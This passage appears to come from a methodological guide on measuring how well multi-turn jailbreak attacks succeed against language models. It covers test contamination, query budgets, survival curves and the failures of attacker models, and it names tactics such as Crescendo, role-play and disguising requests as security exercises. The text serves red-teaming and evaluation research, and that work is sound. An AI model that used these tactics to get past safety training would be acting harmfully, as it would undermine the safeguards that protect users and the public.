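Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can compare how the model behaves on old and new test material. After the developer has finished training a new version, the tester writes new goals that cover the same kinds of harm as the old ones, at the same level of detail. The tester then runs both sets of goals against the old and new versions of the model, with the same attacker, budget and judge.

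Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Fresh set | 42% | 33% | 9 points |

The results on the fresh set suggest that the update lowered the target's ASR by 9 points in general. The other 21 points of the 30-point drop on the old set are specific to that set. A developer who tested only on the old set would report that the ASR had dropped by three quarters, but it dropped by about a fifth on the fresh set.

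The subtraction assumes that both sets would have fallen by the same number of points if the old one had received no special treatment. This assumption is more plausible when the sets start close together, as they do here. The sets also have to be large enough. If each goal gets one attempt and we assume the four results are independent, the 95% margin on the 21-point difference is about ±17 points for sets of 100 goals. For sets of 50, it is about ±25 points, so chance alone could explain the difference.

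Even a reliable difference does not prove contamination, because the two sets may differ in difficulty in a way that the old version did not reveal. For example, if the old attacks relied mostly on role-play, an update that improved the handling of role-play would affect them more. A tester can look for this by running both sets on other models, some weaker and some stronger, that were released before the old set. If the stronger models also do much better on the old set than on the fresh one, a difference in difficulty could explain the gap without contamination.

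Selection can also create a false difference, as it does in replay. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built multi-turn test sets of 500 items from one pool of attacks and ran them on ten models. Randomly selected attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time, while those selected for having broken the most development models succeeded 77.5% of the time. An old set of proven attacks should therefore be compared with a fresh set selected in the same way.

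Targeted patching is harder to separate from contamination. A developer may read about a published tactic and train against it with new examples, without using the test set. The improvement is then real but narrow. To find out how narrow, the tester can vary the goals and the tactics separately. If the ASR falls only on the exact old conversations, the target has probably learned those conversations. If it also falls on the old goals under new tactics, that suggests training on the goals. If it also falls on new goals under the old tactic, that suggests training against the tactic.

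A target model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, including harmless requests. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility because three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. They list other possible causes, including judge errors, real robustness, and failure to understand the altered prompts. Testing harmless requests written in the same form as the attacks would help distinguish these causes.

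### How much direct evidence there is

The most direct evidence comes from tests of safety classifiers on single prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but four other classifiers were more accurate on the new ones.

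Contamination would produce this pattern, but the two sets were not matched. The public attacks are mostly open requests for harm, while the new ones are disguised as requests for business or research purposes. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good classifier might reasonably allow. Young accepts that differences in style could explain the gap and that the results do not prove contamination.

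There is little multi-turn evidence. The closest result comes from Rahman and colleagues, who trained three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. One was trained on general data alone, one on general data plus XGuard-Train, and one on general data plus SafeMTData, an older set of conversations made with ActorAttack.

| Training data | ASR of ActorAttack | ASR of X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 21.4% | 79.2% |
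| General data and SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| General data and XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each safety set helped mainly against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData cut the ActorAttack ASR by more than half but left the model almost as vulnerable to X-Teaming, which a tester using only ActorAttack would have missed. X-Teaming writes its messages live, so the model must have learned something more general from XGuard-Train than the wording of specific conversations. Training on one attack can also protect against another. Rahman and colleagues report a Crescendo ASR of 60% for the original Llama-3-8B and 12% for a version trained on SafeMTData.

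These results show that safety training can be specific to one method of attack, but not that any commercial model has trained on a published multi-turn test. They also do not compare old and fresh goals of equal difficulty. Until someone publishes that comparison for a given model and test set, the accurate entry for contamination is often "unknown", which the disclosure form proposed by Angulo and colleagues allows.

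### Private, refreshed and generated sets

A private set prevents developers from training on the test items themselves. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, splits the prompts in its general safety test into a public practice set and a private official set. It also withholds the attack prompts and technique names for its jailbreak benchmark, which covers only single-turn attacks. Authorized auditors can examine them under controlled conditions, but withholding them makes the results harder for everyone else to check.

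Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one, direct exposure to the items. A model can still learn from the items' source material or from other items built on the same pattern, and a model with web access may find answers during the test. The attacks in the MLCommons benchmark, for instance, come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer can train against the techniques without seeing the test prompts. Testing a hosted model also sends every message to the company that runs it, which makes the set less private after each run unless the company agrees not to keep or train on those messages.

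Regularly replacing the test items limits the damage. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed their method so that testers can rerun it with new attacks and development models. When they rebuilt their single-turn set without any of the original prompts, the ranking of ten models stayed much the same. The rank correlation was 0.822, which corresponds to a different order for 4 of the 45 pairs. But the new prompts still used the same 200 public goals from HarmBench, so a target trained on those goals would keep its advantage.

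A tester can avoid this by having a language model write new goals after the target's training has ended. These goals need human review, because the generator may repeat public goals it has seen or write requests that are not clearly harmful. The target can also be too familiar with the program that turns the goals into conversations. X-Teaming is public and can write new conversations on demand, but a target trained on XGuard-Train has already been trained on its style. In the Qwen experiment, the ASR fell by about half when measured with new X-Teaming conversations, but only by about 15% when measured with ActorAttack.

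Replacing the test set also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because the new set may be easier or harder. Testers can measure the difference by running both sets on at least one model that has not changed.

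## Setting and counting the attack budget

Once the goals are ready, the tester must decide how much work the attacker may do on each one. An attacker with 50 queries will usually achieve more goals than the same attacker with 10, so an ASR means little without its budget. Testers also count budgets in different units, so two tests with the same stated limit can allow very different amounts of work.

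### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose an attacker abandons its first attempt at a goal after 4 turns and starts again. The second attempt succeeds at turn 6, after the program has discarded 3 replies. Someone who reads only the successful conversation will count 6 turns, but the target received 13 queries.

| Unit | Count | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the final transcript | 6 | Exchanges kept in the second attempt |
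| Attempts | 2 | One restart |
| Retries | 3 | Discarded replies |
| Queries to the target | 13 | 4 + 6 + 3 |
| Attacker calls | 13 or more | One per message, plus any planning |
| Judge calls | 13 to 26 | One score per reply, and perhaps a separate check for refusals |
| Tokens the target processes | 23,000 | Depends on message length and on when the retries happen |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Token use grows faster than the number of queries because each query includes the whole conversation history. The figure in the table assumes 100 tokens per message and 400 per reply, with all three retries at turn 5. Under these assumptions, the target reads 17,800 tokens and writes 5,200, although the final transcript contains only 3,000.

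Judge calls belong in the attacker's budget only if the scores guide the attack. A real attacker would need that guidance but not the tester's final verdict. Papers differ on which calls they count. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) counts calls to the attacker model as queries but leaves out calls to its panel of judges. By that definition, the example took at least 26 queries.

Some attacks also query the target outside the conversation. After each turn, Chain of Attack gets a second reply from the target without the history, to see whether the conversation is helping. Foot-in-the-Door tests its opening message on the target before the conversation begins. Zhang and colleagues removed this test from one of their experiments because it bypassed their framework. It is therefore safest to count queries at the connection to the target, where the program can log every message, whatever its purpose.

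Even the name of an attack says little about its budget, as four studies that ran Crescendo show.

| Study | Limits on one attempt | Most queries in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 rounds, including refused ones | 10 |
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective* | 10 turns and 10 retries | 20 |
| *PsychoPass* | 8 turns and 2 retries | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger budget | 5 turns, 10 retries per turn, 50 queries in all | 50 |

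In Russinovich and colleagues' published algorithm, each retry uses up one of the ten rounds, so an attempt with four refusals can have at most six turns. They ran ten independent attempts per goal, for a maximum of 100 queries. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) and *PsychoPass* (2026) both used PyRIT, an open-source testing tool, but with different limits. The table assumes that retries in these two studies did not use up turns. If they did, the maximum would be 10 queries in one and 8 in the other.

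### The same attacks with 50 queries and with 10

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to separate the quality of an attack from the amount of searching it does. The framework divides every attack into five parts: a judge, a strategy, a prompt writer, a method for repairing failed prompts, and a control rule. It runs the conversation itself and limits the number of interactions, counting discarded exchanges toward the limit.

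A budget comparison published in May 2026 tested five attacks on the 159 HarmBench goals, with conversations limited to five turns under both budgets. The larger budget let each attack follow its original design and use up to 50 interactions per goal. The smaller budget allowed at most 10 interactions per goal and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

| Attack | Main restriction under the smaller budget | ASR on GPT-4o, 50 → 10 | ASR on GPT-5, 50 → 10 |
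|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 3 retries per turn, down from 10 | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 1 draft plan, down from 3 | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 1 draft plan, down from 3 | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 1 strategy, down from 10 | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 1 plan, down from 5 | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% |

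The success rates of ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell the most on GPT-4o. Both normally switch to a new plan when the current one fails, which the smaller budget did not allow. Crescendo has no alternative plans, so this restriction did not affect it. Its success rate on GPT-4o rose by 5 points, or about eight goals. This could easily be chance, since the 95% margin on the difference is about ±9 points if we treat the two runs as independent.

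The budget also changed which attack looked better. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming was 13.7 points ahead of Crescendo with 50 interactions but 7.6 points behind with 10. These two attacks used the same judge, but Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door used more lenient ones, so it is safer to compare each of the latter two only with its own results.

The budget also affected comparisons between targets. Under Chain of Attack, GPT-5's ASR was 11.4 points below GPT-4o's with the larger budget and 34.6 points below with the smaller one. A developer could make GPT-5's advantage look three times as large by choosing the smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues changed the limits on interactions, retries and plans together, so it is unclear which restriction mattered most.

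Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger reversal between two single-prompt attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One attack repeatedly rewords the request, and the other, DeepInception, places it inside layers of fiction. In the first comparison, rewording could use up to 25 replies per goal and succeeded on 64% of 50 goals, while DeepInception had one reply and succeeded on 32%. With up to five replies each, DeepInception reached 66% and rewording only 16%. The change in reply limits does not explain the whole reversal, because rewording also went from five starting points to one.

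Two attacks with the same query limit can still use different amounts of compute, because rewording takes extra model calls to write and check each new version. Matching query limits can also put one method at a disadvantage. *Not All Turns Matter* gave multi-turn attacks one attempt of up to five turns and limited PAIR to five refinements so that both made a similar number of target calls, although PAIR's designers had allowed up to 90. The comparison is fair for an attacker with about five queries, but it is weak evidence of how PAIR performs with its full budget.

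### Reporting a curve over queries

A tester can avoid depending on one limit by reporting how success grows with the budget. The program records the number of the query that first achieved each goal, counting across retries and restarts. The curve then gives, for every number of queries *q*:

```
F(q) = (goals first achieved at or before query q) / (all goals tested)
```

Goals that the attacker never achieves stay in the denominator. At the largest *q*, the curve equals the ASR for the whole budget.

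The curve shows how much the choice of limit matters. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested a prompt-refinement attack with 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries per goal. On five open models, its average ASR was 84.4% with 10 queries and 86.8% with 40, so stopping at 10 would have made little difference. On Claude Haiku 5.5, however, the ASR rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40, so a limit of 5 would have missed more than half of the goals the attack achieved with 40.

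A budget can also be too large to distinguish between targets. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that an attack based on simulated conversations succeeded on all 50 goals against Qwen3-8B within 10 attempts, and on 96% against the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Because the attack achieved nearly every goal on both models, any substantial difference in how quickly they fail would be visible only at smaller budgets.

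Two attacks can have very different success rates after a few runs but similar ones after many. Zhang and colleagues ran the prompt writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming up to 15 times per goal, dropping each goal once it had been achieved. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. Comparing them only after 15 runs would have hidden Crescendo's early lead. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend trying the unmodified requests the same number of times, which provides a baseline curve to compare with the attack's.

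Success curves for multi-turn attacks can be misleading at low query counts. If an attack uses its first three messages for background questions, its curve will stay near zero until the fourth query, however well it works afterwards. An attacker set up for 50 queries may also move slowly at first, so its success rate after 10 queries can be lower than it would be under a limit of 10. The tester can check for this by running a sample of goals with the smaller limit.

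### The chance of first success at each turn

A curve of this kind is a standard tool in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied it to multi-turn attacks on AI agents, with the first jailbreak as the event. If *T* is the turn at which an attempt first succeeds, two quantities describe the process:

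```
hazard:     h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)
survival:   S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))
```

The hazard is the chance of a first success at turn *t*, given that no earlier turn succeeded. The survival curve, S(*t*), is the chance that no turn up to and including *t* has succeeded, and the success curve is 1 − S(*t*).

Suppose a tester makes one attempt on each of 100 goals, with a limit of five turns:

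| Turn | Goals not yet achieved | First successes | Hazard | Survival after the turn | Success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% | 46% |
| 4 | 54 | 6 | 11% | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 48 | 3 | 6% | 45% | 55% |

The target had not failed on 45 goals when the test ended, but it might have failed on some of them at turn 6 or later. Such observations are called censored, and they still belong in the analysis.

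If every unsuccessful conversation runs to the same limit, the survival curve is the share of goals not yet achieved at each turn. When some conversations stop early, perhaps because of a technical fault, the Kaplan–Meier estimator accounts for them. It calculates the hazard at each turn from the conversations still running, then multiplies the chances of surviving each turn, as in the formula above. A conversation cut off by a fault after turn 2 counts in the calculation for turns 1 and 2 but not for later turns.

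*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this estimator for models that handle both images and text. It defined failure as the first turn with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and treated dialogues that were still safe at turn 10 as censored. The test dialogues have between 1 and 10 turns, averaging 6.34, so many end well before the limit. The estimator assumes that the reason a dialogue stops is unrelated to its risk of failure. If the attacker gives up whenever the target seems firm, the conversations that continue are those where the attack is more likely to succeed, and the estimated success rate will be too high.

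The hazard falls at turns 4 and 5 in the table, but this could happen without the target becoming more resistant, because easy goals succeed early and leave mostly hard ones. Suppose half of the goals have a 50% chance of success at every turn and the other half have a 5% chance. The overall hazard is 27.5% at the first turn, about 21% at the second and 15% at the third, although no goal has become harder.

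This also complicates comparisons between models. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn medical test in which users say they intend to treat themselves, reports how often a model gives unsafe guidance at a later turn after a safe first reply. The number of conversations with a safe first reply differs between models, so the paper gives the numerator and denominator with each rate. Without them, a model that gives unsafe guidance in most of its first replies could look safe because the rate covers only the few remaining conversations. Such conditional rates are most useful next to the overall success curve.

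### Why the average turn of success misleads

Many papers summarize an attack's speed by the average number of turns or queries in its successful conversations. This average leaves out the failed conversations, so it doesn't show how many turns the attack usually needs. In the table above, the 55 successes came at turn 2.5 on average, but more than half of the goals were still unachieved after turn 3.

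The average turn of success can also fall when the target becomes safer. Suppose an update makes the target resist all the attacks that used to succeed at turns 3, 4 and 5 and changes nothing else. The ASR falls from 55% to 28%, so the target is safer. But the average turn of success drops from 2.5 to 1.6 because only the early successes remain, which makes the updated model seem to fail faster.

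Counting queries has the same problem. Suppose an attacker achieves 4 of 10 goals after 5 queries each and spends 40 queries on each of the other 6:

```
average over successful goals:     (4 × 5) / 4            =  5 queries
average over all goals:            (4 × 5 + 6 × 40) / 10  = 26 queries
total queries per success:         (4 × 5 + 6 × 40) / 4   = 65 queries
```

*Graph of Attacks* (2025) divides the total by the number of all goals, as in the second line. *Break Me If You Can* reports calls "per successful jailbreak", including 7.9 for its own attack and 9.5 for X-Teaming. That phrase could describe either the first line or the third, which differ by a factor of 13 in this example. The third is closest to the number of calls a real attacker would need for each successful jailbreak.

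Talokar and colleagues propose a summary that includes the failures. Their Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery is the sum of the success curve's heights at every step. For the 100 goals above, it is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.46 + 0.52 + 0.55 = 1.91 out of a possible 5. After the update it falls to 1.22, so unlike the average turn of success, it correctly shows an improvement. A higher value can mean earlier successes or more of them, so the curve itself is still worth publishing. The value also depends on the limit, so two results are comparable only if they use the same one.

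The horizontal axis can count strategies instead of turns. Talokar and colleagues do this, defining a strategy as a separate plan for the same goal. They allowed up to ten strategies with ten turns each, so the end of their curve can represent as many as 100 turns. Plotting strategies is useful for measuring how many new ideas an attacker needs, but it hides the difference between a plan that works on the first turn and one that takes ten.

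### What happens in very long conversations

Most of the tests described so far stop after five to ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played a persistent user, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

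They measured length by depth, the number of messages from both sides. A conversation of depth 11 has 6 replies from the target, and one of depth 101 has 51. For the short conversations, they generated two continuations of every message, which produced 2,048 paths in each of ten runs. They sampled 2,500 long conversations for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe at the first reply | Safe at the 6th reply | Safe at the 51st reply |
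|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, most of the decline came within the first six replies. For Gemma on the medical request, the rate fell 47 points over those six replies and 23 more over the next 45. A six-turn test would have detected the decline but understated its size.

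The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so these rates are not survival curves. If a model gives an unsafe reply at turn 4 and a safe one at turn 51, the last column includes only the second. The share of conversations in which every reply was safe can therefore be no higher than the lowest rate in the row, which is 15% for Gemma on the medical request. Earlier unsafe replies also stay in the history and may encourage later ones. We therefore can't learn from the study how likely a model is to fail for the first time at turn 51, which is what an attacker who has had no success so far would want to know.

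The evidence is also narrow. It covers three open models, two requests and one automatic judge, which labelled replies as unsafe without checking whether they achieved the original goal. The first-reply rates for the short conversations come from only 20 replies per row. Salmani and Lewis present the work as a proof of concept and do not claim that length alone causes the decline, since repetition, accumulated context and earlier concessions increase along with it. The results are a good reason to include some long conversations in a test, but they are not a basis for predicting how another model will behave after 50 turns.

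### Choosing a budget from the threat

The right limits depend on whom the test represents and what would stop that person. The numbers below are examples. Where possible, a tester should replace them with numbers based on user logs, prices and account rules.

| Attacker | What stops the attacker | Example budget per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a chat service without message editing | Loss of patience | 3 attempts of up to 15 turns, no retries |
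| Determined individual with API access | Money or an account ban | 200 queries, with retries and restarts |
| Well-funded group | Time, money and skill | Several thousand queries, with several kinds of attacker |

An API user who sends the whole history with each message can delete a refusal and retry using only one more query. If a chat service does not let users edit earlier messages, the test should leave refusals in the history or make the attacker start again.

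An exchange deleted from the conversation stays in the provider's records. If the provider suspends accounts after a certain number of suspicious messages, deleted queries count towards the suspension too. A limit on turns alone would not account for this protection, so the tester can end the attack when the account would be suspended, or report how many accounts the attacker needed.

The budget should also depend on the severity of the harm. For a goal such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could be disastrous and the attacker may be patient, a low ASR after ten queries is little reassurance. The tester should continue until the curve has been flat for some time or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could pay. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured ASR is only a lower bound for an attacker who can continue. Extrapolating the curve is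 risky because the remaining goals are usually the hardest.

Smaller budgets are still useful for routine checks. When Talokar and colleagues cut the number of strategies from ten to five, the average score for completing harmful tasks fell by only about 9% in relative terms. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score fell from 32.3 to 28.0 out of 100. A developer could run the smaller version after every update and the full one for major releases, as long as they compare each result only with earlier results from the same budget.

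The tester should fix the limits before seeing any results and apply them to every goal. Granting extra turns whenever an attack seems close to success would raise the ASR by an amount that nobody could work out later. One run with the largest budget can often cover several threats, with each threat's budget marked on the curve. A threat that does not allow retries needs its own run, because removing retries changes the conversation as well as its length.

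## Checking that the attacker model did its job

A low ASR can mean that the target is safe or that the attacker was weak. The attacker is usually a language model, and it can fail in three ways. It may refuse to write the attack because its developer trained it to avoid harmful requests. It may drift, continuing the conversation but no longer pursuing the goal. Or it may pursue the goal but be unable to adapt when the target resists. In all three cases the target gives no harmful help, so a program that records only the verdict will count the attacker's failure as a successful defense by the target.

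### Refusal, drift and lack of skill

An attacker model that refuses to write attacks can ruin a test. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde et al., 2026) tried Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker on 100 goals, and it produced usable attacks for only 16, 21 and 17 of them against three different targets. The ASR on the first target therefore could not have exceeded 16%, even if the target had complied every time. Of the attackers tested, only the Qwen-3 models wrote attacks consistently. Some refusals are also hard to detect, because the attacker returns a correctly formatted message with no real attack in it.

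An attacker model may refuse more often as a conversation goes on. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) ran 466 four-turn conversations about medical safety, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker writing turns 2 to 4. It refused to write 7.9% of the messages at turn 2, 32.2% at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4. The program did not detect these refusals and sent their text to the target as if a user had written it. The target, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave unsafe replies in 33.7% of conversations at turn 4, but this figure mixes replies to attacks with replies to refusals. The rate for real attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 73%, depending on how many of the unsafe replies followed a refusal.

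A tester who chose the attacker by its refusal rate would have picked the weaker one in that study. The other attacker, GPT-4o-mini, never refused in 1,398 turns. But at turn 2, where refusals were still rare, the same target gave unsafe replies in 28.3% of conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the attacker and 49.4% with Claude. About half of GPT-4o-mini's messages at that turn only restated the request.

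*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gave four attackers the same instructions, the same 70 goals and the same nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a maximally harmful reply from at least one target on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. The transcripts show that Qwen3 did badly because it often told the target its strategy, and sometimes confused the two roles and tried to prevent the harm. If it had been the only attacker, all nine targets would have looked fairly safe. Smaller Qwen-3 models were the only dependable attackers in *ATTCK-R*, which used different instructions, so a model's record as an attacker in one test may not hold in another.

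Attackers can also drift after they succeed. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew or began summarizing once it had obtained harmful help, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking. This lowers the ASR if the judge scores only the final reply, but not if a success at any turn counts.

### The ADVERSA pilot

The ADVERSA study of March 2026 is small, but it reports attacker failures in unusual detail. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations of up to 10 rounds, one for each combination of five goals and three target models. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B to write them instead. The three target models also judged the replies. An attack counted as successful if at least two of them scored the reply 4 or 5 out of 5.

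| Target | Successes | Round of each success | Rounds used | Attacker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 1 and 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 | 41 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 2 | 42 | 0 |

Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had anything to adapt to. In the fourth, against GPT-5.2, the target refused the first message, and the attacker adapted by presenting the request as a security exercise.

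The attacker had been trained on single messages, which caused trouble in long conversations. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, it began to abandon its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the history filling up with polite text from the target, which makes the attacker's writing polite too. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to 10 rounds and told the attacker not to compliment or imitate the target. Owiredu-Ashley does not report how often the attacker drifted in this way before or after these changes, so their effect is unknown.

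The attacker model refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini, twice on one goal and once on another. When it refused, it sent the target nothing but still used up a round, as a later paper by Owiredu-Ashley and three co-authors confirms. The original paper describes this as a loss of 3 of Gemini's 10 possible turns, but its averages imply 3 of 41. If the missing messages had turned both affected conversations into successes, the attack success rate on Gemini would have been 60% instead of 20%, above the 40% on Claude. That is unlikely, since only 1 of the study's 97 scored rounds after the opening ones produced a success.

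The number of conversations is a much bigger problem. One conversation per goal and target is too few to rank the three models, and Owiredu-Ashley does not claim to rank them. Claude's higher rate comes from one extra successful attack. If two models each failed 27% of the time, the number of successful attacks in five conversations each would still differ about 72% of the time.

### What to do about a lost turn

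Lost turns matter more when the attacker refuses often. Suppose two targets are equally safe, and every real attack message has a 10% chance of success against either. Conversations last up to 10 turns. The attacker never refuses when it talks to target A but refuses 30% of the time when it talks to target B, perhaps because something in B's replies sets off its own safety training. If each refusal uses up a turn, the expected success rates are:

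```
target A:   1 − (1 − 0.10)^10         = 65%
target B:   1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.10)^10   = 52%
```

Target B looks 13 points safer, but the attacker caused the entire difference. The tester can handle the lost turns in several ways, though one obvious correction makes the problem worse.

| Treatment of lost turns | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as resistance | 65% | 52% |
| Replace each one with a real message | 65% | 65% |
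| Exclude every conversation that contains one | 65% | 95% |

Excluding conversations in which the attacker refused inflates the success rate, because a failed conversation runs for all ten turns and so has more chances to contain a refusal than one that succeeds on its first turn. This rule removes about 98% of B's failures but only 64% of its successes. Excluding whole goals leaves a milder set than the original list if the attacker refuses mainly on the most harmful goals.

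It is safer to exclude only the lost turn and compare the targets after the same number of delivered messages. After five delivered messages, both targets in the example have a success rate of 41%. A conversation that ends before its fifth delivered message is censored, and the survival methods from the previous section can handle it.

Replacing a refusal from the attacker keeps the conversation at its full length. The program asks the attacker again, up to a fixed number of times, and then switches to a backup attacker. This takes extra calls to the attacker but no queries to the target. It works poorly if the attacker agrees to write only a weak message, or if it refuses every time, as Llama-3.3-70B did on most goals. If a refusal has already reached the target, the program should delete that exchange and rerun the conversation from that point, because the refusal may affect every later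 reply.

A tester who replaces lost turns should also publish the success rate with those turns counted as resistance. If the two rates are close, the choice of treatment hardly matters, but a large gap shows readers that the attacker's refusals are affecting the result.

### How much the attacker's capability matters

An attacker that never refuses or drifts may still be too weak for its target. In the largest study of this problem, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench goals. They first fine-tuned the 22 attackers to remove refusals, which could distort the comparison. For each pair, they took the best result from four attack methods, counting a success if any of up to 25 tries worked. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and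 reasoning.

Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak. For most targets, the ASR followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two scores. With the median values across targets, the curve is:

```
gap         =  logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
logit(ASR)  =  1.73 × gap − 0.79            where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )
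```

For a target that scores 50%, this predicts an ASR of 9% if the attacker scores 30%, 31% if it scores 50%, and 51% if it scores 62%, which is about the score of the strongest attacker in the study.

The curve also complicates comparisons over time. If a tester keeps the same attacker while the targets become more capable, the ASR will tend to fall, even though real attackers can switch to better models too. Published results for an attack method also depend on the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4, a highly capable attacker at the time.

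The formula is only a rough guide for multi-turn tests, because three of the four attack methods refine single prompts and only Crescendo uses a multi-turn conversation. Four early Llama models were also much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

Smaller multi-turn studies support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *MUSE* (2025) reports an ASR of 22.2% with a 30-billion-parameter attacker and 15.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over five runs against Llama-3-8B. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025) analyzed more than 6,000 exchanges between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The correlation between harm and the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio was 0.51, so relative size explained about a quarter of the variation in harm. The attacker's refusal rate predicted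 harm much better, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In that study, average harm also varied more with the choice of attacker than with the choice of target.

A good method can make up for a small attacker model, so general capability isn't all that matters. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang et al., 2026) gave the attacker a short running record of what had failed and why, and deleted the failed exchanges from the target's history. On HarmBench goals with GPT-4o mini as the target, a small Mistral attacker with this record succeeded on 36.7% of goals within five attempts. A larger Mistral attacker using three older methods succeeded on between 2.2% and 11.2%, with the same query limit. With Crescendo, the larger attacker did worse than the smaller one on this target.

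Training can have a similar effect. In *SEMA*, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker that succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench goals across three targets, with one attempt per goal. A tester therefore can't judge an attacker by its size or general benchmark scores, and has to measure how well it attacks.

### Checks before trusting a low success rate

The most direct check is to run the attacker against a control target, a model the tester already knows to be vulnerable, with the same goals, budget and judge as in the real test. If the ASR is unexpectedly low, something in the setup is broken, and the tester can't treat a low ASR on the real target as evidence of robustness until they find the fault.

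A good control refuses direct requests but complies under competent attacks. A model that complies with everything can show that messages are getting through, but not that the attacker has any skill. Hagendorff and colleagues checked this by sending their goals to the targets as plain requests. DeepSeek-V3 gave maximally harmful replies to 4.3% of these requests, whereas at least one of the four attackers drew such a reply for 90% of the goals, so the attackers clearly made a difference.

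An attacker that succeeds against an easy control may still fail against a more capable target. By the formula from Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on about 66% of goals against a target that scores 30%, but on only 4% against one that scores 80%. The tester should therefore add a control close to the real target in capability, such as an earlier version of the same model with a known weakness that the developer has since fixed.

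Using several attackers guards against the weaknesses of any one. The best attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' study succeeded on 90% of goals, and all four together succeeded on 97%. Even a strong method may not be the best for every target. Zhang and colleagues found that CrescendoX beat both of the attacks it combines on 19 of 21 targets, but not on the other two. The attackers should come from different model families, so that they are less likely to refuse the same goals. Each attacker's results should appear in a separate row as well as in a combined figure, because four attackers together have four times the budget of one.

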